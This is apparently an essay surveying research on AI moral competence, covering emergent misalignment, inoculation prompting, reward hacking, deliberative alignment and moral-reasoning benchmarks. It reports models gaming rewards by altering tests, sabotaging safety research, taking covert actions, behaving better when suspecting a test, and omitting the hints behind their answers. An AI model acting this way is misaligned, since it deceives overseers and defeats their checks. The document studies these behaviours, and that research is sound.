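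### Explanations of the broader change

Nadaf describes two kinds of explanation. In the first, the training examples serve as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who plants flaws in other people's programs is probably not a nice person, so the model becomes more likely to write as such a person on every subject. In the second, the adjustments that make the model better at writing insecure code also happen to change its other behaviour, as a side effect with no particular meaning.

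To test this, Nadaf looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a careful one when both give the same answer. The model had such a pattern before any fine-tuning, and much of it was common to four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to a model that hadn't received the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

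These results favour the first explanation, though not conclusively. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the pattern may be involved in more than character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* cites other evidence against a simple switch to an evil persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests instead that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. That would explain why models get worse in general, but it doesn't by itself explain why a request from a teacher should protect them.

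### Describing the same act differently

If a model learns from what its examples suggest about the speaker, describing the speaker differently should change what it learns, even when the answers stay the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this on harmless habits. They trained a model on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the training did less to teach the model to use Spanish without being told to.

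Tan and colleagues then trained models on insecure code with an instruction telling the model that it was malicious and evil. When the instruction was removed after training, the models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than models trained without it. The same instruction also reduced misalignment from two other sets of training data. One of these expressed harmless but eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and had made models somewhat misaligned when used without the instruction. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that left out the flaws did not. They suggest that the teacher's request in the earlier experiment protected models in the same way.

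Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the training requests to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour. In four settings, this reduced the models' learning of the behaviour without much loss of useful skills. Requests that more effectively produced the behaviour before training also more effectively prevented the model from learning it.

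Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a program asked to fix some code might instead change the test so that it always reports success. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on realistic programming tasks where it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious people and sabotage research on AI safety. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

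People make similar distinctions. A child who bluffs at cards isn't practising dishonesty, because all the players have agreed to allow bluffing. An Aristotelian could say that the habit a person forms depends on how they understand the act, so bluffing at cards and lying to a friend form different habits.

Tan and colleagues give a more modest explanation of their results than this comparison suggests. An instruction that predicts the behaviour makes it less surprising, so training needs to change the model less. Even a very bad reason, such as "you are evil", can work as the instruction. They also found that, after inoculation, merely telling a model that it writes insecure code could still bring back the misaligned answers, which remains puzzling. These experiments are strong evidence that the description of an act affects what a model learns from it, but they don't show that the model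 acts for the reason in the description.

### A learner that takes correction

Another approach builds reasons into the learner. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) does this for a simulated robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People also use the bridge, and the robot might knock them into the water. Others fall in by themselves and will drown unless the robot pulls them out.

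The robot's moral reasoning uses default rules, which derive an obligation from a fact but can be overridden by other rules. The robot starts with no rules and can learn two.

- If someone is on the bridge, don't push anyone off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

At each step, the program receives a list of the morally relevant facts and finds the rules that apply. If no action would satisfy all of them, a higher-priority rule overrides a lower one, and if the program has no priority between them, it picks one at random. When the robot has an obligation not to do something, the program removes the forbidden moves and the robot continues its delivery. An obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, is handled by a separate part of the program that has learned how to do it.

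A moral judge then reviews what the robot did. The judge can be a person, though in these experiments it was another program. If the robot has violated an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the fact that grounds it. If the robot doesn't have a rule linking the two, it adds one. It then ranks that rule above the rules it acted on.

Suppose the robot knows both rules but doesn't rank them. Someone is drowning, and a woman on the bridge is blocking the only quick way to reach him. The robot chooses between the rules at random, picks the one against pushing, and moves aside. The judge tells it that there was a person in the water and that it should have gone to the rescue. The robot then ranks rescuing above not pushing, and the next time it goes straight across. This is closer to how people teach one another than a penalty of −1, because the judge tells the robot which fact mattered.

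Dargasz compared this robot with one that learned from rewards alone. For that second robot, a formula gave moral rewards enough weight to outweigh the delivery. The table gives results from three simulated worlds, with 1,000 runs in each case. Dargasz changed the second and third worlds after training.

| Situation | Robot with reasons | Robot with rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Original world: runs with a rescue, out of runs where someone fell in | 631 of 631 | 874 of 874 |
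| Original world: people pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |
| People fall in at a new place: rescues | 99 of 396 | 61 of 791 |
| The person blocking one bridge now blocks the other: people pushed off | 438 | 195 |

In the original world, the robot without reasons did better. It learned that it could wait a moment for the woman to move and still reach the drowning man in time. It also learned where people usually fell in, and went there to wait for them. The robot with reasons did what the judge had taught it and pushed someone all 44 times its two rules conflicted. Dargasz thinks it was reasonable to put the rescue first, since the judge didn't know how long people took to drown.

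Another test makes this defence harder to accept. Dargasz placed the robot in the conflict 1,000 times, with an even chance that a collision would push the person in and a 10% chance at each step that the swimmer would drown. The robot pushed someone 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it pushed people almost as often but completed only 413 rescues. Its priorities were fixed, so it couldn't take into account that the rescue would probably fail. Knoks and Slavkovik make the same objection to a reward-based method that ranks values in a fixed order. They argue that the importance of a promise or a danger depends on the case.

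The robot also learned obligations that differed from the judge's. The judge regarded stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, while the robot had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge expected it to rescue whoever fell in first, but it went to whoever was nearest. So it sometimes pushed a person into the water on its way to a rescue, then rescued that person before the one it had set out to save.

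Both robots failed badly when Dargasz changed their environment. When people began to fall in at a different place, the robot with reasons still concluded that it ought to rescue them, but it went to the old place. When the person blocking one bridge moved to the other, it pushed people off without detecting any conflict. Its rules were sound in these cases, but the parts of the program that put them into practice had learned the wrong thing from rewards, as the program that collected keys had. Giving a system reasons therefore doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization in the parts that carry them out.

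Training on reasons makes the robot easier to repair. After people began to fall in at the new place, Dargasz had to retrain only the part that carries out rescues, whereas the robot trained on results needed a new set of weights and complete retraining. She could also inspect the robot's rules to see why it had done something. This is limited evidence of moral agency, because the programmer supplied the list of relevant facts and the robot accepts whatever the judge says, so a judge from Huck's town could have taught it to return people to slavery.

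### Training on explained principles

A language model can take an explanation in ordinary words, so a programmer doesn't need to list the relevant facts for it. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI described in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and others at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used the method to teach two models a set of principles against deceiving people. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as hiding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% before this training to 0.4% afterwards.

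The trained models also said more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the models suspecting a test. The fall from 13% to 0.4% also doesn't show how much the principles contributed compared with practice at behaving well. Separating the two requires training models on the same good behaviour with and without the reasons for it, then testing them on new cases where the reasons would make a difference. The inoculation experiments have a similar design, since they keep the behaviour the same and change the description, but they teach bad behaviour.

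The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, describes the character and conduct the company hopes for. Anthropic relies heavily on explanation in it, trying to give reasons for what it asks and generally preferring good judgment to strict rules. It also says that it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than about its skill at moral theory, since many people who know no theory handle real situations wisely.

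One argument in the constitution resembles the lesson of the insecure-code experiments. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions an emotional problem, even when this wouldn't help. Besides learning the rule, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. On this view, training always teaches a character as well as a behaviour, so the reasons for a rule need to make sense to the learner.

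The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It tells Claude to keep to these even when it meets an argument it can't answer. It also asks Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgments. These limits raise the difficulty that Podschwadek saw when he doubted that makers could both guarantee good behaviour and produce an agent that deserves praise. Anthropic explains these limits too, partly on the grounds that training is imperfect and Claude's values may have gone wrong without anyone, including Claude, knowing. An agent that accepted this would have a reason to defer, just as a teacher has a reason to ask a colleague to mark her favourite pupil's work.

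It is hard to tell from Claude's agreement whether it accepts the reasons or only repeats them. Anthropic concedes that training on the document influences Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a child who agrees with her parents.

### Fixed rewards and responsibility

Some philosophers think that no improvement in training could make such a system responsible. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes an agent whose reward is 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. Learning can't change this, because it only improves how the agent gets whatever its reward function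 specifies. If cheese stands for something bad and grapes for something good, the agent can't knowingly and competently do the good thing or learn to want to. Sripada concludes that it isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does.

Unlike many arguments against responsibility, this one doesn't depend on determinism or the laws of nature. Sripada also considers several ways to avoid its conclusion. Giving the agent a larger world with more choices doesn't change its aim, and adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable. A second reward function that selects the first would itself be fixed in advance. One could instead reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. But someone else could reward an agent for doing whatever selfishness requires, and such an agent might work out a moral principle but have no motive to follow it.

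People who start with very different beliefs can converge on the truth, given enough evidence. The most interesting proposed solution to this problem is that agents with different rewards might likewise converge on good aims. Sripada replies that the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, not to the beliefs themselves. Evidence changes beliefs, as experience changes an agent's choices, but it doesn't change that standard.

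The argument assumes that a trained agent aims at its reward. Goal misgeneralization is a reason to doubt this, because the program that collected useless keys earned nothing for them. After training, a system usually acts on what it has learned without using the reward function, and what it has learned may be better or worse than the reward. Sripada allows for something similar in people, who can become attached to things that no reward specified in advance, such as a football team they used to watch with their father. But this weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because an agent has no more control over aims that came from an accident of training than over aims that came from an engineer.

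Susan Wolf's view of praise suggests a better objection. On her view, someone who can't help doing right may still deserve credit because she grasps the reasons for it. If so, a fixed good aim doesn't rule out praise, even if a fixed bad one rules out blame. Sripada needs a further argument to show that an agent with a fixed aim, good or bad, isn't responsible.

Aristotle considered a similar challenge, that everyone pursues what seems good to them and nobody controls what seems good. He answers that we are partly responsible for our characters, because our own acts formed them, and therefore for what seems good to us. He adds that if the challenge were right, virtue would be no more voluntary than vice. His first answer works less well for a reinforcement learner, whose acts during training form its habits but not the rewards that shape them. It may not work well for people either. Sripada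 takes seriously the theory that human beings are also reinforcement learners, with rewards set by biology, though he considers it an open empirical question. If the theory is true, Sripada's argument applies to both shopkeepers.

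## Testing whether language models weigh moral considerations or imitate those who do

Sripada's argument is about what a system trained on rewards could ever become. Researchers who test language models study the narrower question of what existing systems respond to when they judge a moral case. If you ask a model whether a shopkeeper may overcharge a child who doesn't know the price of bread, it will answer no and explain why. The model may have weighed the child's ignorance and her loss, or it may have produced the answer that usually follows such a question, since its training text included many examples.

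### Why acceptable answers aren't enough

Early tests mostly compared models' verdicts with people's. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments, and reported that it agreed with people about 92% of the time. Members of the public soon found that it would approve of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. *Discerning What Matters* describes later work in which language models scored higher than people on ethics questions but made basic mistakes that people rarely make. Researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content.

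In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, Joshua May and others published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests. They argue that acceptable answers establish only moral performance, and that moral competence requires basing answers on the relevant considerations. A system that only imitates may fail on cases unlike anything in its training. UAB Reporter gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant. The roadmap identifies three obstacles to testing for competence.

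- The facsimile problem: a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without doing any.
- Moral multidimensionality: many considerations bear on a case, and whether one of them matters can depend on the others. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party.
- Moral pluralism: norms differ between cultures and fields, so there is often no single set of correct answers to test against.

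Haas and her colleagues want adversarial tests that use new cases to catch an imitator. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which makes the son the child's half-brother as well as its father. A model that judges by resemblance may object to incest, although none has occurred. They also want tests that could confirm competence directly, by changing details of a case and checking that the answer changes only when it should. When a husband lies, for example, the answer should depend on whether the lie is about a party, but not on which day he tells it.

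Neither kind of test solves the problem of pluralism, and the roadmap suggests that solving it may take an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

### Finding what matters in an untidy story

Most test cases point out the morally relevant facts to the model. The question about the child includes both the fact that she doesn't know the price and the word "overcharge", so the moral issue is obvious. In a real shop, an onlooker would have to notice that a small girl had handed over a large coin and got very little change, while also taking in the queue, the new till and the smell of bread.

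In *Discerning What Matters*, Daniel Kilov and colleagues gave models and people five tasks based on a story: find its morally relevant features, weigh them, say why each one matters, reach an overall judgment, and identify any further information they would need. Other people then compared the answers in pairs and said which was better at each task.

The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research and six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. Four models did better than people at finding the relevant features, and four did better at identifying missing information. These advantages were modest. The figures for GPT-4o imply that people would prefer its list of relevant features to the human one about 58% of the time.

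For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did worse than people at finding the relevant features. The implied preference for Claude's list fell from about 53% to 41%. Two models also did worse than people at weighing the features. All six still did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the three that did worse at finding relevant features, was better than people at noticing missing information.

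This supports the suspicion that ordinary test cases make the models look better than they are, but it doesn't show exactly why. The new stories were unfamiliar and contained irrelevant details, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't draw on remembered discussions or because the details distracted them. Separating these explanations would require testing the same stories with and without those details. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers, which makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second a little less serious.

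The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the general public. Perhaps ordinary people reason about everyday dilemmas as well as philosophers do. Or perhaps the judges, who were ordinary people themselves, didn't notice what the philosophers did better.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, weighted by importance, for what good reasoning should include or avoid. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in all. A second language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

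The researchers used half of the dilemmas to test 14 models that write out their thinking before they answer, and graded that thinking. The table shows the share of the criteria that the models satisfied.

| What the criteria check | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
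| Weighs considerations against one another | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helps the person decide | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoids harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models were best at avoiding harm and worst at weighing considerations, which is the skill most relevant to moral competence. But a model can satisfy a criterion about what to avoid by saying nothing, so the high scores in the last row are less impressive than they look. The other scores partly reflect how much a model writes. Small models often beat larger ones from the same company, and the researchers suspect this is because the small ones spell out more of their steps. When they corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families compared.

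It's also unclear what a good score would be. To check the rubrics, two groups of experts each wrote careful answers to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similar scores suggest that the rubrics don't favour one side, but they also show that a philosopher who reasons well about a case can miss much of what another philosopher put in the rubric.

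In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the benchmark underrates the models. Lazar also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, so he contributed to both the sceptical case and the reply to it. He and Zhu asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. In 100 cases, the rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 83.6% to 89.0% of the considerations in the human rubrics. When the same models answered the dilemmas instead, their answers met only about 70% of the human criteria.

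Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human rubrics. The benchmark's instructions say that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. Applying that standard, GPT-5.4 and another model rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results are good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Much smaller models did almost as well at writing rubrics. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, included 85.7% of the human considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The measure doesn't penalise irrelevant considerations, so a model that lists as many as it can will probably include most of the human ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a sound argument is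 a different ability.

The rewritten criteria have a similar weakness. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, passed 4,013 of those with positive weights, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 3,956. More general criteria are easier to meet with general answers, which a facsimile would be good at producing.

Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the human ones. Almost two-thirds of the surplus concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting steps to take. The models added more points about duties and rights than the philosophers did, but slightly fewer about consequences. This suggests that the models are thorough, although advice on how to reason well would suit almost any dilemma.

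Pluralism is also a problem for both studies. About 83% of the experts who wrote the rubrics came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. In a separate set of 150 cases, models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They did best with Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, scoring about 65%, and scored 58% with Aristotle's virtue ethics. Naming the theory makes the standard clearer, but it tests whether a model can apply someone else's moral outlook, which an imitator might also do well.

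### Mature language and actual choices

A person's reasons are supposed to be connected to her choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined this connection in 13 models using six well-known dilemmas, including the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg was less interested in what people thought Heinz should do than in how they justified it. He described six stages of moral reasoning, from fear of punishment, through respect for law and social order at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

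Models gave more than 600 answers to moral dilemmas, which language models then sorted into Kohlberg's stages of moral development. They put 86% of the answers at stages 5 and 6. About 20% of human answers reach those stages, and roughly half are at stage 4. Even the smallest model mostly talked about principles, and each model stayed at nearly the same stage from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, and think that training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it.

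That may be true, but high scores are weak evidence for it. A model doesn't have to pass through a child's stages to learn something that adults know. A model that stays at one stage can still take account of the differences between the cases. A committed Kantian, for example, would appeal to the same principle in all six dilemmas and still give different answers. Kasat and colleagues concede that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what companies train models to say, and that the models doing the grading have had similar training.

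Their more striking finding is that some models' reasons didn't fit their choices. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, for instance, tended to justify actions that the researchers classed at stage 3 or 4 with reasons from the highest stages. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1, did this less. Kohlberg, however, thought that people could support either choice at any stage. Someone might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of principle, so the refusal probably doesn't have a stage of its own, and the mismatch may not be hypocrisy.

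Other studies separate the reasons models give from their decisions without relying on stages. In 2025 Keenan Samway and colleagues gave models more than 600 trolley problems. The models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. That year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to general test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A written justification, or even the reasoning that a benchmark grades, may therefore leave out what determined the answer.

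Many people would also fail a test of whether the reasons they give produced their choices. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers whether they agreed with a series of moral statements, then secretly reversed some of the statements. Most volunteers missed at least one of the changes, and many then argued for a view they had just rejected. If giving reasons that didn't produce one's choice showed a lack of moral competence, most people would have little moral competence.

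### Changing one detail at a time

Researchers can test what a judgment depends on, without trusting the explanation given for it, by changing only one detail of a case, as Cushman did with Jenny and the hot metal. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues did this with language models in 2024. They used causal diagrams as templates for moral stories, so that they could vary whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent caused it by acting or by doing nothing. Much like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged harm less permissible, and more intended, when it was a means to the agent's goal or when the agent could have avoided it. Whether the agent had acted or done nothing made no clear difference to the judgments of either people or models.

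Also in 2024, Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated eight psychological experiments on moral and legal judgment with four models. GPT-4 came closest to the human results. But even where the models followed the human pattern, they tended to exaggerate it, partly because their answers varied less than people's.

Models' moral judgments also often change with details that shouldn't matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so the models' advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. People didn't show this bias. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional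 content shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Irrelevant details affect people's moral judgments too. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas changed their judgments about as much as it changed other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Susceptibility to irrelevant details therefore shows that something other than the moral reasons is influencing the answer, but not that the person answering lacks moral competence.

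A convincing test must vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details. A model that condemned everything would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details, such as labels, without responding to reasons. A model whose verdict depended on what a child knew, but not on the colour of her coat, would come closer to the receptivity to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require of a responsible agent.

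A system could pass this test by imitation, because predicting what most people would say about the two cases also requires noticing the child's ignorance and ignoring her coat. The most informative cases are therefore ones where people are known to go wrong, such as moral luck. Kneer and Machery found that the extra blame for an unlucky agent mostly disappears when people compare him with a lucky one. Blaming the unlucky agent more would suggest that a system imitates people's separate judgments rather than following the reasons they give on reflection. By this standard, the models Almeida tested look more like imitators, because they exaggerated people's tendencies instead of correcting them.

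### Agents with a decision to make

A model may discuss a dilemma well but act badly when it faces one. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, an environmental monitor detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the agent has instructions to send a link instead of answering directly.

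Libert and colleagues avoid the problem of pluralism by asking whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, without saying which choice is right in the ordinary versions of these cases. They set four conditions.

- Stability: rewording the situation doesn't change the choice.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the choice shifts in one direction or not at all.
- Decisiveness: the model doesn't choose differently each time it faces the same situation.
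- Pareto viability: if everyone involved prefers one option and those in authority permit it, the model takes it.

To test these conditions, they wrote each case in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Further runs added information that made one option clearly better. Suppose a model recommends the upgrade in 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and then 30% of runs as the price rises. The rate moves 30 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 100 points in total but ends only 60 points lower, so its monotonicity score is 60/100 = 0.6 before a correction for chance. The overall score combines all four conditions, and a zero on any one makes the total zero. The table shows the results for four of the models.

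| Model | Chemical leak | Upgrade | Data policy | Largest swing between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 99 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 97 points |

A swing of 99 points means that a model almost always took an action under one wording and almost never under another with the same moral content. Eight of the nine models had at least one swing of more than 50 points. Doing well at one job didn't predict doing well at another. Libert and colleagues conclude that no model followed a coherent policy across the three jobs. They suggest that it doesn't yet make sense to speak of aligning such agents with human values or intentions.

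The instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such an agent, but most models did respond sensibly to the stakes. The monotonicity score was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the price was trivial and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

It's also debatable whether an agent should be decisive when it faces a real dilemma. In the data-policy case, GPT-5.4 always chose correctly when one option was clearly better, but its choice varied with the wording when both were defensible. A reasonable person might also waver between defensible options, though the wording would hardly decide her choice. Claude was decisive in the same case and nearly always gave the customer a direct answer. But it sometimes answered directly even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents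 contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online, which removed the reason for a direct answer. For a test of responsiveness to reasons, this failure is more worrying than GPT-5.4's wavering.

Libert and colleagues did not give people the same test, and people might not do very well on it. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people, but only 22% chose the same programme when the description said that 400 would die. The difference was 50 points, though Tversky and Kahneman had chosen their wording to produce one. Researchers also cannot ask a person to make the same decision 100 times without her remembering the earlier ones.

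### Why the results conflict

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. *Discerning What Matters* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, while Zhu and Lazar used much stronger ones from 2026. None of these studies tested a model released since September 2026, so their scores may be out of date.

But the results also differ when the model is the same. GPT-5.4's rubrics included 88% of the philosophers' considerations, yet it had the lowest average score of the nine models that Libert and colleagues tested. These results are compatible because the tasks are so different. A model can list the reasons for and against disclosing a policy even if the phrasing of its instructions determines what it does.

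Scoring matters at least as much. In *MoReBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking got the lowest mark for weighing considerations. When Zhu and Lazar had the same grader mark the final answers instead, Gemini came first of 13 models, even before they rewrote the criteria. Companies such as Google usually publish only a summary of a model's thinking, so Gemini's low mark may reflect the summary more than its reasoning. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what the models can do.

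Together, the studies support the view that the models they tested encode a great deal of information about what can matter morally, and that their judgments often respond to it. The models are less good at picking out morally relevant features among irrelevant ones, and irrelevant features influence their choices. They therefore do more than repeat stock phrases, but their judgments are too inconsistent to conclude that moral reasons determine them.

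### Looking inside the model

A good enough imitator would pass any test of behaviour, so researchers also examine what happens inside a model while it answers. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported that BERT, an early language model, had an internal pattern that roughly separated acts people approve of from acts they condemn. This shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it.

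Interfering with a model's internal workings is more informative. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sebastian Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon, who disabled parts of language models and identified clusters of artificial neurons specialised for different kinds of moral concern. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that a model playing text-based adventure games behaved less immorally when they strengthened patterns associated with morality. Nadaf's experiments on reckless and careful speakers used a similar method. These studies show that such patterns can influence what a model does. But a pattern could do this by making the model sound like a decent person, and a model that only imitated moral reasoning would sound that way too.

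A stricter test would check whether a particular reason affects the model's verdict. A researcher could use two versions of the bread story that differ only in whether the customer knows the price. While the model reads the version in which she knows it, the researcher replaces the internal activity that represents her knowledge with the corresponding activity from the other version. If the model now says that the high price is unfair, its verdict depends on whether it represents her as knowing the price. To check that the verdict didn't change just because the model was disturbed, the researcher can swap the activity that represents the colour of her coat, which should have no effect. Researchers already use this technique, called activation patching, to study how models recall facts and do arithmetic, but none of the moral experiments above includes such a test.

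Neuroscientists have done a comparable but much cruder experiment with people. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. The volunteers then gave less weight to what an agent had believed, and judged failed attempts to harm someone more acceptable than they otherwise would have. Their judgments evidently depended on the agent's state of mind, and the researchers could show this without asking the volunteers to explain themselves.
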